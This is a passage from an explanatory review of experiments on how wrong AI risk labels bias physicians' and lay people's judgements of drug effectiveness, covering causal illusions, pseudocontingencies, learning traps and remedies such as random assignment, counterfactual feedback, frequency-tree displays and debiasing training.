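The explanations would be easier to separate if physicians predicted each patient's chance of recovery just before seeing the outcome. If they are deferring sensibly, two equally surprising outcomes should change their next prediction by the same amount, whether or not the outcomes fit the label. If the label changes how they read outcomes, an unexpected recovery by a "lowly sensitive" patient should change their next prediction less than an equally unexpected failure. A doctoral thesis by Razi gives some reason to expect the second pattern. In its learning experiments, people learned faster from confirming than from disconfirming feedback, even when the feedback was marked as false.

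## How does acting on a label hide the evidence against it?

A physician could weigh every outcome fairly and still end up with a false belief, because the physician's own decisions affect which outcomes occur. In Vinas and colleagues' experiment with the working drug, physicians treated an average of 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the "lowly sensitive" ones. More of the first group should therefore have recovered, as the AI's labels implied.

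A short formula gives the size of the difference. If a drug works equally well under both labels, the share of patients with a given label who recover is:

recovery rate = base rate + ΔP × treatment rate

The working drug had a base rate of 20% and a ΔP of 0.5. On average, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients should therefore have recovered (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.893), against about 48% of the others (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.557). Subtracting one from the other removes the base rate:

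gap in recovery = ΔP × gap in treatment rates = 0.5 × 0.336 ≈ 17 percentage points

This gap comes entirely from the physicians' choices, and it grows as they follow the label more closely. A physician who treated every "highly sensitive" patient and no "lowly sensitive" one would see a gap of 50 points, the largest possible. With no untreated patients in the first group and no treated patients in the second, that physician couldn't work out the drug's effect in either. So the more closely physicians follow a wrong label, the more the totals seem to support it, and the fewer cases they have that could show it is wrong.

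The table gives the counts to expect from the average treatment rates, for thirty patients with each label.

| | Working drug, highly sensitive | Working drug, lowly sensitive | Useless drug, highly sensitive | Useless drug, lowly sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 18.8 | 11.7 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| Treated, stayed ill | 8.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Untreated, recovered | 0.6 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 13.3 |
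| Untreated, stayed ill | 2.6 | 10.6 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| All recoveries | 19.4 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

With the working drug, five more "highly sensitive" patients recover, but comparing treated and untreated patients separately makes the difference vanish.

Unbalanced treatment made that comparison harder. The average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which is very few for judging how often such patients recover without the drug. Sixty patients divided this way give about as much information on whether the drug's effect differs between the labels as 36 patients divided evenly. The average treatment rate for "highly sensitive" patients was so close to 100% that many physicians probably treated all of them, leaving no untreated patients in that group for comparison.

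However, physicians could also have tested the label by looking only at treated patients, and they had plenty of evidence to do so. The average physician gave the working drug to 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, more in both groups than an even split would have provided. Missing evidence therefore does little to excuse the belief that the drug cured a larger share of the "highly sensitive" patients who took it.

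The self-made gap might explain why ratings of the working drug differed by label, but it doesn't explain the difference for the useless drug. The useless drug has a ΔP of zero, so the formula gives no gap at any treatment rate, yet its ratings differed by label about as much as the working drug's did.

### Did treating fewer patients lower the ratings?

Treatment choices might still affect beliefs in some other way. The 2025 experiments with lay people offer the best evidence, because Vinas and colleagues randomly assigned the tight and ample budgets. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another, to test whether the tight budget lowered ratings for patients with the unfavourable label by making people treat fewer of them.

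In both experiments, the budget had no statistically significant effect on these ratings once the analysis controlled for treatment rates. For patients with the favourable label, the budget changed neither treatment nor ratings.

Vinas and colleagues describe the mediation as complete, which seems too strong. With the useless drug, the budget's total effect was 0.333 in standardised units, of which 0.207 passed through treatment rates and 0.126 did not. The 0.126 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), but it is more than a third of the total. For the working drug, only the general pattern is usable. The two published parts, 0.682 and 0.060, should add up to the published total of −0.393, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

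The analyses also concern the effect of the budget rather than the label. They suggest that people who treat fewer "non-sensitive" patients because of cost come to think less of the drug for those patients. They do not show that the label lowered ratings in the same way, by leading people to treat fewer of these patients. Lay people with ample budgets rated the working drug differently for the two groups even though they had treated both almost equally.

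For the physicians, there are only correlations between how often each one treated a group and how highly they then rated the drug for that group. The last column of the table converts these correlations into rating points using the published standard deviations.

| Drug | AI label | Correlation between treatment rate and rating | Rating points for every three extra patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|
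| Works | Highly sensitive | 0.15 (not significant) | 1.4 |
| Works | Lowly sensitive | 0.40 | 3.3 |
| Useless | Highly sensitive | 0.23 | 1.8 |
| Useless | Lowly sensitive | 0.57 | 4.5 |

If treating more patients does raise ratings by these amounts, the difference in treatment between the two groups would explain 5 to 11 of the 18.5 points for the working drug and 7 to 19 of the 20.4 points for the useless drug. The ranges are wide because the relationship is much stronger for "lowly sensitive" patients.

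Even these ranges may be too generous. A physician who decides early on that the drug does little for "lowly sensitive" patients will stop giving it to them, so treating less will correlate with lower ratings even if it didn't change any belief. Vinas and colleagues favour the view that treating less led to lower ratings, but acknowledge that their design can't prove it.

Research without labels gives some support to their view. In *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment* (Blanco, Barberia and Matute, 2014), people used a useless medicine more often if they thought it had no side effects, and the more they used it, the more likely they were to believe that it worked. The absence of side effects could have made people more willing to give the medicine, and so exposed them to more recoveries that followed it, even though it is no evidence that a medicine works.

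### Why frequent treatment makes a useless drug look good

The unlabelled version of the task shows how strong this false belief can be. In *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information*, Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2015) asked 64 psychology students to treat forty patients with one fictitious medicine and then forty with another. Only one of the medicines worked. The table compares the students' ratings with the physicians' ratings, which are averaged over the two labels.

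| Task | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it | Treatment rate | Mean rating | Correct rating (ΔP × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no labels, useless drug | 75% | 75% | 72% | 54.4 | 0 |
| Physicians, AI labels, useless drug | 70% | 70% | 58% | 57.4 | 0 |
| Students, no labels, working drug | 75% | 12.5% | 82% | 70.3 | 62.5 |
| Physicians, AI labels, working drug | 70% | 20% | 73% | 60.3 | 50 |

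The physicians' average rating of the useless drug was close to the students', which suggests that the AI's labels mainly made an existing illusion stronger for one group of patients and weaker for the other. The comparison is rough because the participants, the number of patients and the recovery rates differed. The physicians also treated a smaller share of their patients, which should have weakened their illusion, so the labels could have strengthened it without the averages showing this.

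The students told the two medicines apart better than the physicians did. They rated the working one 16 points higher than the other, while the physicians' average ratings of the two differed by about three points. The absence of labels may not be the reason, because every student tried both medicines and could compare them, whereas each physician saw only one.

The more often the students used the useless medicine, the more they tended to believe it worked. The standardised coefficient was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.57 among physicians for "lowly sensitive" patients. The link between treating and believing can therefore occur without an AI or a label.

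In such a task, people could have fallen into the illusion or chosen their way into it. Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute (2021), in *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality*, removed the choice by showing people finished medical records in blocks of nine:

| | Recovered | Stayed ill |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 4 | 2 |
| Untreated | 2 | 1 |

Two thirds of the patients in each row recover, so the drug does nothing. But treated patients who recovered make up four of the nine records, more than any other kind, because treatment and recovery are both common. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues cite earlier research in which people believed more strongly in an effect when the supposed cause was more common, even though the outcome was just as likely without it.

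The usual explanation is that people weigh the four kinds of case unequally. They pay most attention to treated patients who recover and least to untreated patients who stay ill. Blanco and colleagues point out in the 2015 paper that unequal weights can be sensible when treatment and recovery are both rare, because seeing them together is then much more informative than seeing neither. The weighting misleads people when recovery is common, because most of the treated patients who recover would have recovered anyway.

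Learning theories such as the Rescorla–Wagner rule instead explain the illusion as a stage that people pass through before they have seen enough cases. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues let participants decide how many blocks to view, up to ten, and expected those who stopped early to believe in the drug most. People who made hasty decisions in a separate task had stronger illusions, but the results suggested that seeing fewer patients did not explain the link.

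Unequal weights can be turned into a prediction for the physicians. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, describes a formula by Masasi Hattori and Mike Oaksford, the dual-factor heuristic, which did best among 41 models of how people judge whether two things go together:

H = √[P(O | C) × P(C | O)]

The first term is the share of treated patients who recover, and the second is the share of recovered patients who had been treated. Untreated patients who stay ill don't appear in the formula. For the useless drug, the first term is 0.7 under both labels, but the second equals the treatment rate. H is therefore √(0.7 × 0.783) ≈ 0.74 for the "highly sensitive" group and √(0.7 × 0.368) ≈ 0.51 for the other. The next table compares this gap in H with the gaps in the physicians' ratings and in overall recovery, all in points out of 100.

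| Gap between the two labels | Working drug | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' ratings | 18.5 | 20.4 |
| Overall recovery | 17 | 0 |
| Dual-factor heuristic | 7 | 23 |
| Correct answer (ΔP) | 0 | 0 |

So a physician who never believed the AI's forecast, but treated the two groups unequally for some other reason, could still have rated the useless drug about 23 points higher for one group. This weakens what had looked like the best evidence that the label itself affected beliefs. The same shortcut predicts a gap of only seven points for the working drug, where nearly all recoveries followed treatment under either label.

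Each shortcut fits only one of the two experiments. The physicians may have judged the working drug by overall recovery and the useless one by something like the dual-factor heuristic, but they could not have known in advance which drug they had. Continued belief in the label explains the similar gaps more simply. However, the calculation uses average treatment rates, and a proper test would apply each formula to every physician's own sixty patients.

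### Common things seem to belong together

Another explanation doesn't require people to remember which patients recovered. It began with research on stereotypes. In 1976, David Hamilton and Robert Gifford asked whether people could come to think badly of a minority group just because it was small. According to Neeson, in *Two Key Studies of Stereotypes*, they gave 40 undergraduates information about two invented groups, one with 26 members and the other with 13. Each member did one thing, good or bad:

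| | Good behaviour | Bad behaviour | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Group B | 9 | 4 | 69% |

The groups behaved equally well, but the students overestimated how much of the bad behaviour came from Group B and liked its members less. Other researchers have replicated the finding. In *The moral foundations of illusory correlation*, for example, participants again rated the smaller group less favourably and attributed a higher percentage of negative behaviour to it.

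This illusory correlation has a different origin from those in the inkblot and handwriting studies. Nobody had any expectations about "Group A" and "Group B", so the false link must have come from the frequencies. Hamilton and Gifford thought that a rare behaviour by a member of a rare group stands out and is easier to remember. Klaus Fiedler proposed instead that people notice which group and which behaviour are more common, then assume that the two belong together and that the rarer group goes with the rarer behaviour. Fiedler and others call such a conclusion a pseudocontingency.

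*Contingency inferences from base rates* (Pivecka, Ingendahl and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example with twelve patients. Six of the nine who receive treatment X get well, as do all three who receive treatment Y. Treatment Y has the better record, but because most patients received X and most got well, X can easily seem to be the one that works.

Tracking two totals is much easier than tracking every combination, which Fiedler and Kutzner present as the method's appeal in *Pitting base rate driven heuristics against conditional reasoning in multivariate contingency assessment*. Pivecka and colleagues add that the method is often right, since things that are both common in a sample tend to go together in the wider population.

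The AI's labels couldn't have created a pseudocontingency by themselves, because each label went to exactly thirty patients. The physicians created the imbalance by treating one group often and the other less often. An experiment by Tobias Vogel and colleagues, which Pivecka and colleagues describe, suggests that people can draw separate conclusions for separate groups. Participants saw twelve patients for each of four diseases and judged which of two treatments worked better for each disease. For every disease, they favoured the treatment that seemed better from the totals, although the individual cases supported the other one.

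If labels work like diseases, Fiedler's account predicts that both of the physicians' drugs will seem to work better for "highly sensitive" patients than for "lowly sensitive" ones. Neither the overall recovery rates nor the dual-factor heuristic predicted this gap well for both drugs. Treatment and recovery were both common among "highly sensitive" patients, so either drug should seem to work for them. Among "lowly sensitive" patients, the treatment and recovery rates for the working drug were both near half, which gave no clear sign of whether it worked.

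The account doesn't easily explain how physicians rated the useless drug for "lowly sensitive" patients. Only 37% of these patients received the drug and 70% recovered, so the physicians should have linked recovery with withholding the drug and judged the drug harmful. The scale started at zero, so they couldn't report harm, but they could have answered zero, and their average answer was 47. Either they relied on something besides the totals, or many of them chose the middle of the scale because they were unsure.

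Researchers have not settled why people perceive illusory correlations between groups and behaviour. The results in *Implicit and Explicit Illusory Correlation as a Function of Political Ideology* fit both Fiedler's account and Kruschke's theory, in which people first learn about the common group and then attend to whatever makes the rare one different.

### Avoidance and learning traps

People in the cases so far misjudged evidence they could see, but avoiding something can remove the evidence altogether. Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, studied this with a computer game called BeanFest. Players see one bean at a time and decide whether to eat it. The beans differ in shape and number of speckles. Good beans add ten points of energy and bad ones take away ten, but players find out what a bean does only by eating it.

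After three rounds with 36 beans, 88 students correctly identified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones. A player who mistakes a bad bean for a good one eats it and discovers the error, but one who mistakes a good bean for a bad one avoids it and keeps the false belief. To test whether losses were instead more memorable than gains, Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they told some players what every rejected bean would have done. These players learned about good and bad beans equally well, although they had just as much opportunity to dwell on the bad ones.

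Their last experiment most closely resembles the situation of an overseer with a wrong label. Before playing, 75 students read a tip, supposedly from a successful earlier player, that round beans with few speckles were good or that they were bad. A second player vouched for the tip, which was false for some students. Students falsely told that these beans were good soon learned otherwise, and by the fourth one they avoided them as reliably as students who had been correctly warned. Those who received a false warning mostly kept avoiding the good beans, and did far worse than everyone else in the final test.

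The tip had to be convincing. In an earlier version with milder wording and no second player, the tip had no reliable effect overall. About half of the students acted on it at first, and only those students showed the same pattern.

Avoidance explained only part of the tip's effect. Among students for whom the beans were good, the correlation between the tip and their final accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when Fazio and colleagues controlled for how many of the beans each student had eaten. Some students apparently relied on the tip in the test, regardless of what they had experienced during the game.

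The physicians got more feedback than the bean players, since they learned what happened to every patient, treated or not. But a physician who withheld the drug could not see whether that patient would have recovered with it. When the drug worked, eight in ten of the untreated "lowly sensitive" patients stayed ill, and nothing about them showed that the drug would have cured many of them.

False optimism is also harder to correct in the drug task than in the bean task. A bad bean reduces energy every time someone eats it, but seven in ten patients recover after taking the useless drug. A physician who wrongly expects the drug to help "highly sensitive" patients gives it to most of them and sees most of them get better. Following the labels leaves the physician with few untreated "highly sensitive" patients, who are needed to correct that belief, and few treated "lowly sensitive" patients,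 who are needed to correct the belief that a good drug fails them.

The average physician still treated some "lowly sensitive" patients, so avoidance can't have hidden all the evidence. It probably hid more from some physicians than from others, because treatment rates for these patients varied widely, especially with the useless drug, and some physicians probably treated only a handful.

Avoidance can also stop people from learning which features of a case matter. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015), 101 people played beekeepers who decided which hives to harvest. The bees varied in four ways, such as number of legs and body pattern, and were dangerous only if they had a particular combination of two features. Harvesting from friendly bees earned two cents, and a sting cost ten.

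Suppose the dangerous bees are those with two legs and double wings. A beekeeper who is stung may decide that two legs are the warning sign and avoid all two-legged bees from then on. The rule seems to work perfectly because it prevents every sting. But the beekeeper also avoids two-legged bees with single wings, and so never learns that they are harmless.

Half of the participants learned about a hive only by harvesting from it, and the rest also learned about the hives they avoided. In a final test, the first group chose correctly 71.5% of the time and the second 81.5%. The first group's choices also fitted a single-feature rule more closely, so these participants were not just guessing more often. Yet they didn't earn significantly less in the test, partly because a few people in the other group harvested almost everything. Someone can therefore hold a false rule without earning noticeably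 less.

In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) call such a stable false belief a learning trap. They found that people fell into it even after changes to the task that should have helped. Only about a fifth of participants learned the two-feature rule, while nearly half settled on a one-feature rule. *The role of attentional processes* tracked the eye movements of 324 participants in two similar experiments, and many again relied on one feature and missed rewards.

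Overseers might be especially tempted to decide by an AI label alone, because it comes with a claim about who will benefit. An overseer who withholds a drug from everyone labelled "lowly sensitive" might never discover that it works well for the younger patients among them. None of the four experiments with wrong labels could show this, because the patients differed only in their labels.

In the 2015 paper's computer simulations, learners fell into the trap when they could concentrate on one feature and saw outcomes only for the hives they chose. Rich and Gureckis then showed the same kind of learner an equal share of outcomes, but from hives picked at random. These learners developed no lasting bias, even though they had no more feedback than the ones that became trapped.

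## Which outcomes must feedback show for overseers to recover?

Rich and Gureckis's simulated learners stopped falling into the trap once their choices no longer determined which outcomes they saw. An organisation that deploys an AI could help its overseers in a similar way, by changing which outcomes they see or how it displays them. This only works if the outcomes contain the information overseers need, and the outcomes of sixty patients contain less of it than one might expect.

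### How precisely can sixty patients measure a drug?

Chance affects every estimate of ΔP. The usual measure of this is the standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the truth. If n₁ treated patients recover with probability p₁, and n₀ untreated patients recover with probability p₀, then:

standard error of ΔP = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

The average physician in the working-drug experiment by Vinas and colleagues treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and left three untreated. The standard error of the difference in recovery rates is √(0.21/27 + 0.16/3) ≈ 0.25, or 25 points on the rating scale. Most of it comes from the three untreated patients. About half the time, none of the three would recover, and the physician might conclude that nobody gets better without the drug.

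The table gives the standard error for other divisions of patients, again for the working drug.

| Patients seen | What the physician estimates | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 27 treated, 3 untreated | Drug's effect under one label | 25 points |
| 54 treated, 3 untreated | Drug's effect under one label | 24 points |
| 24 treated, 6 untreated | Drug's effect under one label | 19 points |
| 15 treated, 15 untreated | Drug's effect under one label | 16 points |
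| 15 treated, 15 untreated, for each label | Difference in effect between the labels | 22 points |
| 30 treated, 30 untreated, labels combined | Drug's overall effect | 11 points |

Moving three patients from treatment to no treatment greatly reduces the standard error of the difference between the labels, while doubling the number of treated patients barely changes it. Even an equal split leaves a standard error of 22 points. With sixty patients, the difference would have to be about 62 points for a standard statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 40-point difference equally reliably would take about 145 patients, and a 20-point difference about 580.

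An overseer can compare the labels more precisely by assuming, as the earlier calculations of how far to trust the label did, that untreated patients recover equally often under both. The comparison then needs only the treated patients, and the average physician's choices would give a standard error of 14 points instead of 29. The assumption was true in the experiment, but it could easily fail in a hospital, where an AI might label patients "highly sensitive" partly because they are in better general health.

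The drug's overall effect is easier to measure. If physicians had combined the cases under both labels, the choices they made would have let them estimate either drug's effect with a standard error of about 12 points. They rated the useless drug 57 on average, nearly five standard errors too high, so a shortage of cases can't explain the overestimate.

Combining patients across labels can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose that, with or without the drug, 80% of "highly sensitive" patients and 40% of the others recover. A doctor treats 24 of the 30 patients in the first group and 6 of the 30 in the second. Overall, 72% of treated patients recover and 48% of untreated ones, so the drug appears to raise the recovery rate by 24 percentage points. It is safer to calculate ΔP separately for each label and then average the two results, which correctly gives zero here.

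*Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* (Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro, 2019) reports moderate evidence that showing people more cases makes no difference to the causal illusion, the false belief that a supposed cause affects an outcome. Some participants saw 48 cases and others 288, with no link between the supposed cause and the outcome. The illusion was no weaker in the second group, even though six times as many cases reduce the standard error by more than half. This counts against the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which predicts that the illusion should fade with experience. It also suggests that an overseer who misreads sixty outcomes may still be wrong after seeing six hundred.

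### Letting chance decide who gets the drug

The most direct way to get the missing cases is to assign treatment at random within each label. Both groups then include treated and untreated patients in similar proportions, so the overseer's choices can't create a gap in recovery between them. Random assignment also prevents doctors from giving the drug mainly to the sickest patients, which would distort ΔP.

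When the drug works, on average half of the untreated patients stay ill unnecessarily. An even split would leave 30 patients untreated and result in about 15 fewer recoveries, compared with about eight fewer under the physicians' own choices.

But the split doesn't have to be even. If six patients with each label had been randomly chosen to go without the drug, only about six of them would have stayed ill unnecessarily. The standard error for the difference between the labels would have been 27 points, slightly below the physicians' 29. So a small random holdout would have tested the label a little better than following it did, while harming fewer patients and dividing the harm equally between the groups. The estimate of the drug's overall effect would have been slightly less precise, with a standard error of 13 points instead of 12.

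None of the four experiments with wrong labels assigned treatment at random. The closest evidence comes from the 2025 experiment by Vinas and colleagues, in which lay people with ample budgets gave a working drug to both groups at similar rates. These participants still rated the drug higher for the favoured group, so balanced cases alone are probably not enough for overseers to recover.

Telling people that treatment was assigned by chance doesn't seem to help either. Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025), in *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, showed 260 people the records of 48 headache patients, half of whom had taken a useless drug. In both halves, 18 of 24 patients recovered. Some participants saw a coin toss decide each patient's treatment, while the others learned nothing about how it was assigned. The average rating of the drug's effectiveness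 was 54.5 with the coin toss and 52.5 without it, and the correct rating was zero.

In a second experiment with another 260 people, the researchers explained why trials use random assignment and excluded anyone who couldn't then identify its purpose. The ratings were 50.5 with the coin and 48 without it.

Both groups saw equally balanced evidence, so these experiments tested the effect of knowing about random assignment, not of random assignment itself. They still show that balanced evidence did little to stop participants from crediting the drug. The one-sided scale probably inflated the ratings, as Ng and colleagues found with the light and the shocks, but answers to another question support the same conclusion. Nearly nine in ten participants said that the untreated patients had recovered naturally, but about seven in ten gave the drug at least part of the credit when asked about the treated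 patients.

Barreiro and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Miguel Vadillo and colleagues, in which people tried to stop flashes on a screen with a joystick that did nothing. Participants rated the joystick as less effective if they had also seen asterisks that did stop the flashes. Seeing another cause, like the mines in the tank game, may therefore lower such ratings more than a general reminder that other causes exist.

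### Seeing what the other choice would have done

Feedback can sometimes show how a different decision would have turned out. If an overseer dismisses an AI's warning about a tumour, a later examination can still show whether the tumour was there. But if a patient goes untreated, no examination can show whether they would have recovered with a drug. Only a simulation can show the outcomes both with and without the drug, because its designers decide them.

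If a simulation showed both outcomes for all sixty patients, and each patient's two outcomes were unrelated, the standard error for the difference between the labels would fall to about 16 points, the same as with 120 evenly divided patients. The physician could also follow the label every time without losing any evidence.

This kind of feedback helped Fazio and colleagues' bean players and Rich and Gureckis's beekeepers, who had otherwise been avoiding the options they misjudged.

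But people may not interpret those outcomes fairly. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017), 40 adults repeatedly chose between pairs of symbols that earned rewards with different probabilities. Half saw only the result of their own choice, and half also saw what the other symbol would have given them. The researchers estimated how strongly each kind of result changed people's expectations.

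The group that saw both results learned about as much, on average, from the symbol they rejected as from the one they chose. But they learned more from results that suggested they had chosen correctly, whether the chosen symbol did well or the rejected one did badly. The best-fitting model used only two learning rates, one for these confirming results and one for disconfirming results.

Suppose a physician has the same bias and counts confirming outcomes twice as heavily as disconfirming ones. The physician always gives the useless drug, but a simulation also shows what would have happened without it. Patients recover 70% of the time either way. The physician's estimates would settle at about 82% with the drug and 54% without it, an imaginary benefit of nearly 30 percentage points. Additional outcomes wouldn't correct this, because the physician would weight them the same way.

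The symbols meant nothing to the participants, and each group had only 20 people, so the size of the bias in a medical task could be quite different. Even so, showing both outcomes seems a better remedy for an overseer who has been avoiding the evidence than for one who has been misreading it.

### Counting for the overseer

Misreading might matter less if people didn't have to remember the cases. A computer could easily keep the eight counts the overseer needs and update them after every patient. Whether this helps seems to depend on how the computer displays the counts.

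*Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions* (Barreiro, Del Carpio and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 256 people each saw the results of an invented headache trial in one of four formats. The recovery rate was 75% for both treated patients (18 of 24) and untreated patients (6 of 8), so the drug was useless.

| Format | Mean effectiveness rating (correct answer: 0) |
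|---|---|
| One patient at a time | 59 |
| Table of numbers | 54 |
| Table of happy and sad faces | 45 |
| Frequency tree | 40 |

A frequency tree splits all the patients into treated and untreated, then splits each group into those who recovered and those who didn't. The tree and the faces both clearly did better than viewing patients one at a time, but the table of numbers did not. The researchers suspected that the tree worked because it stated how many people were in each group. But adding these totals to the table in a second experiment with 390 people hardly changed the ratings, and colouring the rows didn't help either.

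The researchers also asked people in the second experiment how they had reached their answer. Among those whose replies could be classified, the 34% who had looked only at treated patients rated the drug 72 on average. The 45% who had compared the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients rated it 24 on average. In a third experiment, with 251 people, those who saw a tree gave lower ratings than those who saw a table of numbers (36 against 50) and were more likely to compare recovery rates.

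Some people noticed that the proportions were equal but still gave a high rating. A few seemed to think the question asked what share of treated patients recovered, which was 75%. This makes it more likely that some of the physicians, whose average ratings for the favoured group were close to 70, misunderstood their question in the same way. Other participants reasonably objected that the trial was small or its groups unequal, since with only eight untreated patients the standard error is about 18 points.

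Nobody appears to have tested such displays with AI labels. A reasonable design would draw one tree for each label and another for all patients together. The separate trees would show whether the label mattered, and the combined tree would give a steadier estimate of the drug's effect, as long as treatment rates were similar under both labels. The display could also state the recovery rates and their difference, so the overseer wouldn't have to calculate them. It would also need to show uncertainty, because after twenty patients there might be only one untreated "highly sensitive" patient, and a recovery rate of 0% or 100% based on one patient would mean very little.

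### Teaching people to look for untreated patients

Another approach is to train the overseer instead of changing the feedback. Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013), in *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, tried this with 60 teenagers at a summer camp. In a session of about 80 minutes, the researchers first used demonstrations to persuade the teenagers that a small piece of ordinary ferrite, worn on the wrist, improved physical and mental performance. They then explained why the demonstrations had proved nothing, and why a fair test compares what happens with a product to what happens without it.

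Half of the teenagers did a drug task after this training, and half did it before. Each teenager tested a useless drug and one that worked, with forty patients per drug.

| | Treatment rate, before training | Treatment rate, after training | Mean rating, before training | Mean rating, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless drug | 75% | 56% | 62 | 31 |
| Working drug | 86% | 66% | 70 | 72 |

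The training halved the teenagers' rating of the useless drug without making them more sceptical of the one that worked. About half of the improvement was associated with treating fewer patients. The rest suggests that trained teenagers also interpreted the same evidence differently, perhaps by paying more attention to untreated patients who recovered.

*A large-scale study and six-month follow-up* (Martínez, Matute and colleagues, 2024) repeated the training with 1,668 students in 40 Spanish schools. Trained students believed less in the useless drug and gave it to 53% of patients, while students who had attended an astronomy workshop instead gave it to 66%. Six months later, about half of the effect on beliefs remained, although the new task was about injecting aliens and did not mention medicine.

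The follow-up result is less certain than the immediate one. Unlike the comparison students, the trained students had done a similar task six months earlier, so practice could explain some of the difference.

Reading about the principle is much less effective than the full session. In *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, Chow, Goldwater and colleagues (2024) gave some participants one page on why clinical trials include untreated patients. In a second experiment, they added three short practice examples with feedback. Across both experiments, the instructions lowered ratings of a useless drug by about seven points on a scale from −100 to 100. When most patients recovered, people still believed the drug worked.

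About one in twelve participants in those experiments treated every patient or none, so they couldn't have calculated ΔP. The instructions seemed to help mainly by leading people to treat fewer patients. In a later experiment that showed all the results on one screen, the instructions improved judgements directly, which is a good reason to combine training with a count display.

Training also seems to help people who can't choose whom to treat. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* describes versions of the training for undergraduates that reduced false beliefs even when participants only watched. This matters for overseers whose organisation decides who receives treatment.

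None of these tasks included labels, and the training might not transfer easily. It teaches people to withhold a drug more often, but an overseer who believes the AI may withhold it mainly from "lowly sensitive" patients, as the 2025 participants on tight budgets did. That would add untreated patients to a group that already had plenty and remove the treated ones needed to show that the label was wrong. Training for overseers should therefore ask them to look for untreated patients under the favourable label and treated patients under the unfavourable one.

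The teenagers' task was also easier in one respect, because they were told to find out whether the drug worked. An overseer usually also has to help each patient, which makes it harder to withhold a drug that might work.

### What feedback has done in studies with AI

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* is the best summary of feedback in human–AI experiments, and is the 2026 version of the paper that reported how few such studies show outcomes. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 74 studies that had compared people working with an AI to people and AI working alone. They measured synergy, which is positive when the combination does better than the better of the two alone.

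Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with outcome feedback. The table gives average synergy in standard deviations, with 95% credible intervals.

| Studies | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback | Advantage of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

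The overall advantage is tentative because its interval just includes zero. The result is stronger for studies with explanations, but only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help only if people can use outcomes to check how reliable the AI is.

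That is plausible, but none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally. Studies that provided feedback may have differed from the others in ways the reanalysis couldn't fully account for, such as how easy the AI's errors were to notice. But Berger and colleagues checked many study characteristics, and the direction of the results stayed the same.

The figures are also weak evidence about whether people can learn that a label is wrong. Feedback in these studies usually gave the correct answer after each case, as in the ship task, whereas a physician sees only whether the patient recovered. The typical study had only 30 cases and a single session, which gave people little time to learn. Most studies reported average performance over the whole session, which could hide improvement towards the end and make feedback look less useful than it was.

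Feedback can make people use an aid less well. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1986 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, in which people judged from three grades whether students had earned honours. A simple rule was right 70% of the time, and the researchers warned participants that they were unlikely to beat it. Most tried anyway and did worse than the rule. Participants departed from the rule more often when they received feedback, perhaps because seeing individual outcomes encouraged them to look for patterns that weren't there.

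Liang and colleagues had more success by telling people both their own overall accuracy and the aid's. In one of their tasks, participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with help from an algorithm that they knew was right 70% of the time. Without help, people got about 95% of the easy displays right but only about 52% of the hard ones. Participants learned to ignore the algorithm on easy displays and rely on it for hard ones.

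The equivalent for an AI label would be a regular report on whether the label predicts who benefits from treatment better than someone could without it. In the physicians' task, this report would have shown no advantage for the label. The report would have to compare treated with untreated patients under each label to avoid the self-made gap in recovery.

### When nobody can go untreated

It would be wrong to withhold a drug already known to save lives just to test an AI, but testing the label doesn't always require that. The label is mistaken if the drug works as well for "lowly sensitive" patients as for the others, and physicians could discover this by treating patients despite their label. If they had treated all sixty patients, the standard error for the difference in recovery between the labels would have been 12 points. Using that difference to test the label again assumes that the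 two groups would recover equally often without the drug. With a proven drug, treating everyone can therefore be both the kindest policy and a good test of the label, although physicians would learn nothing more about whether the drug works.

A hospital could use old records for the untreated group by running the AI on patients from before the drug was available and counting how many recovered under each label. If it found 250 such patients per label, the average physician's standard error for the difference in the drug's effect would fall from 29 points to about 15, without leaving anyone else untreated. The comparison would be fair only if the illness and the rest of the care had stayed the same.

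Some evidence suggests that people would use such information. Chow and colleagues describe an experiment by Fernando Blanco and Helena Matute in which participants first learned from a separate series of cases that an outcome was common anyway. These participants then had a much weaker illusion that a useless cause worked than people who hadn't seen those cases. An overseer could likewise start by reviewing the outcomes of a few dozen past patients who had no access to the drug.

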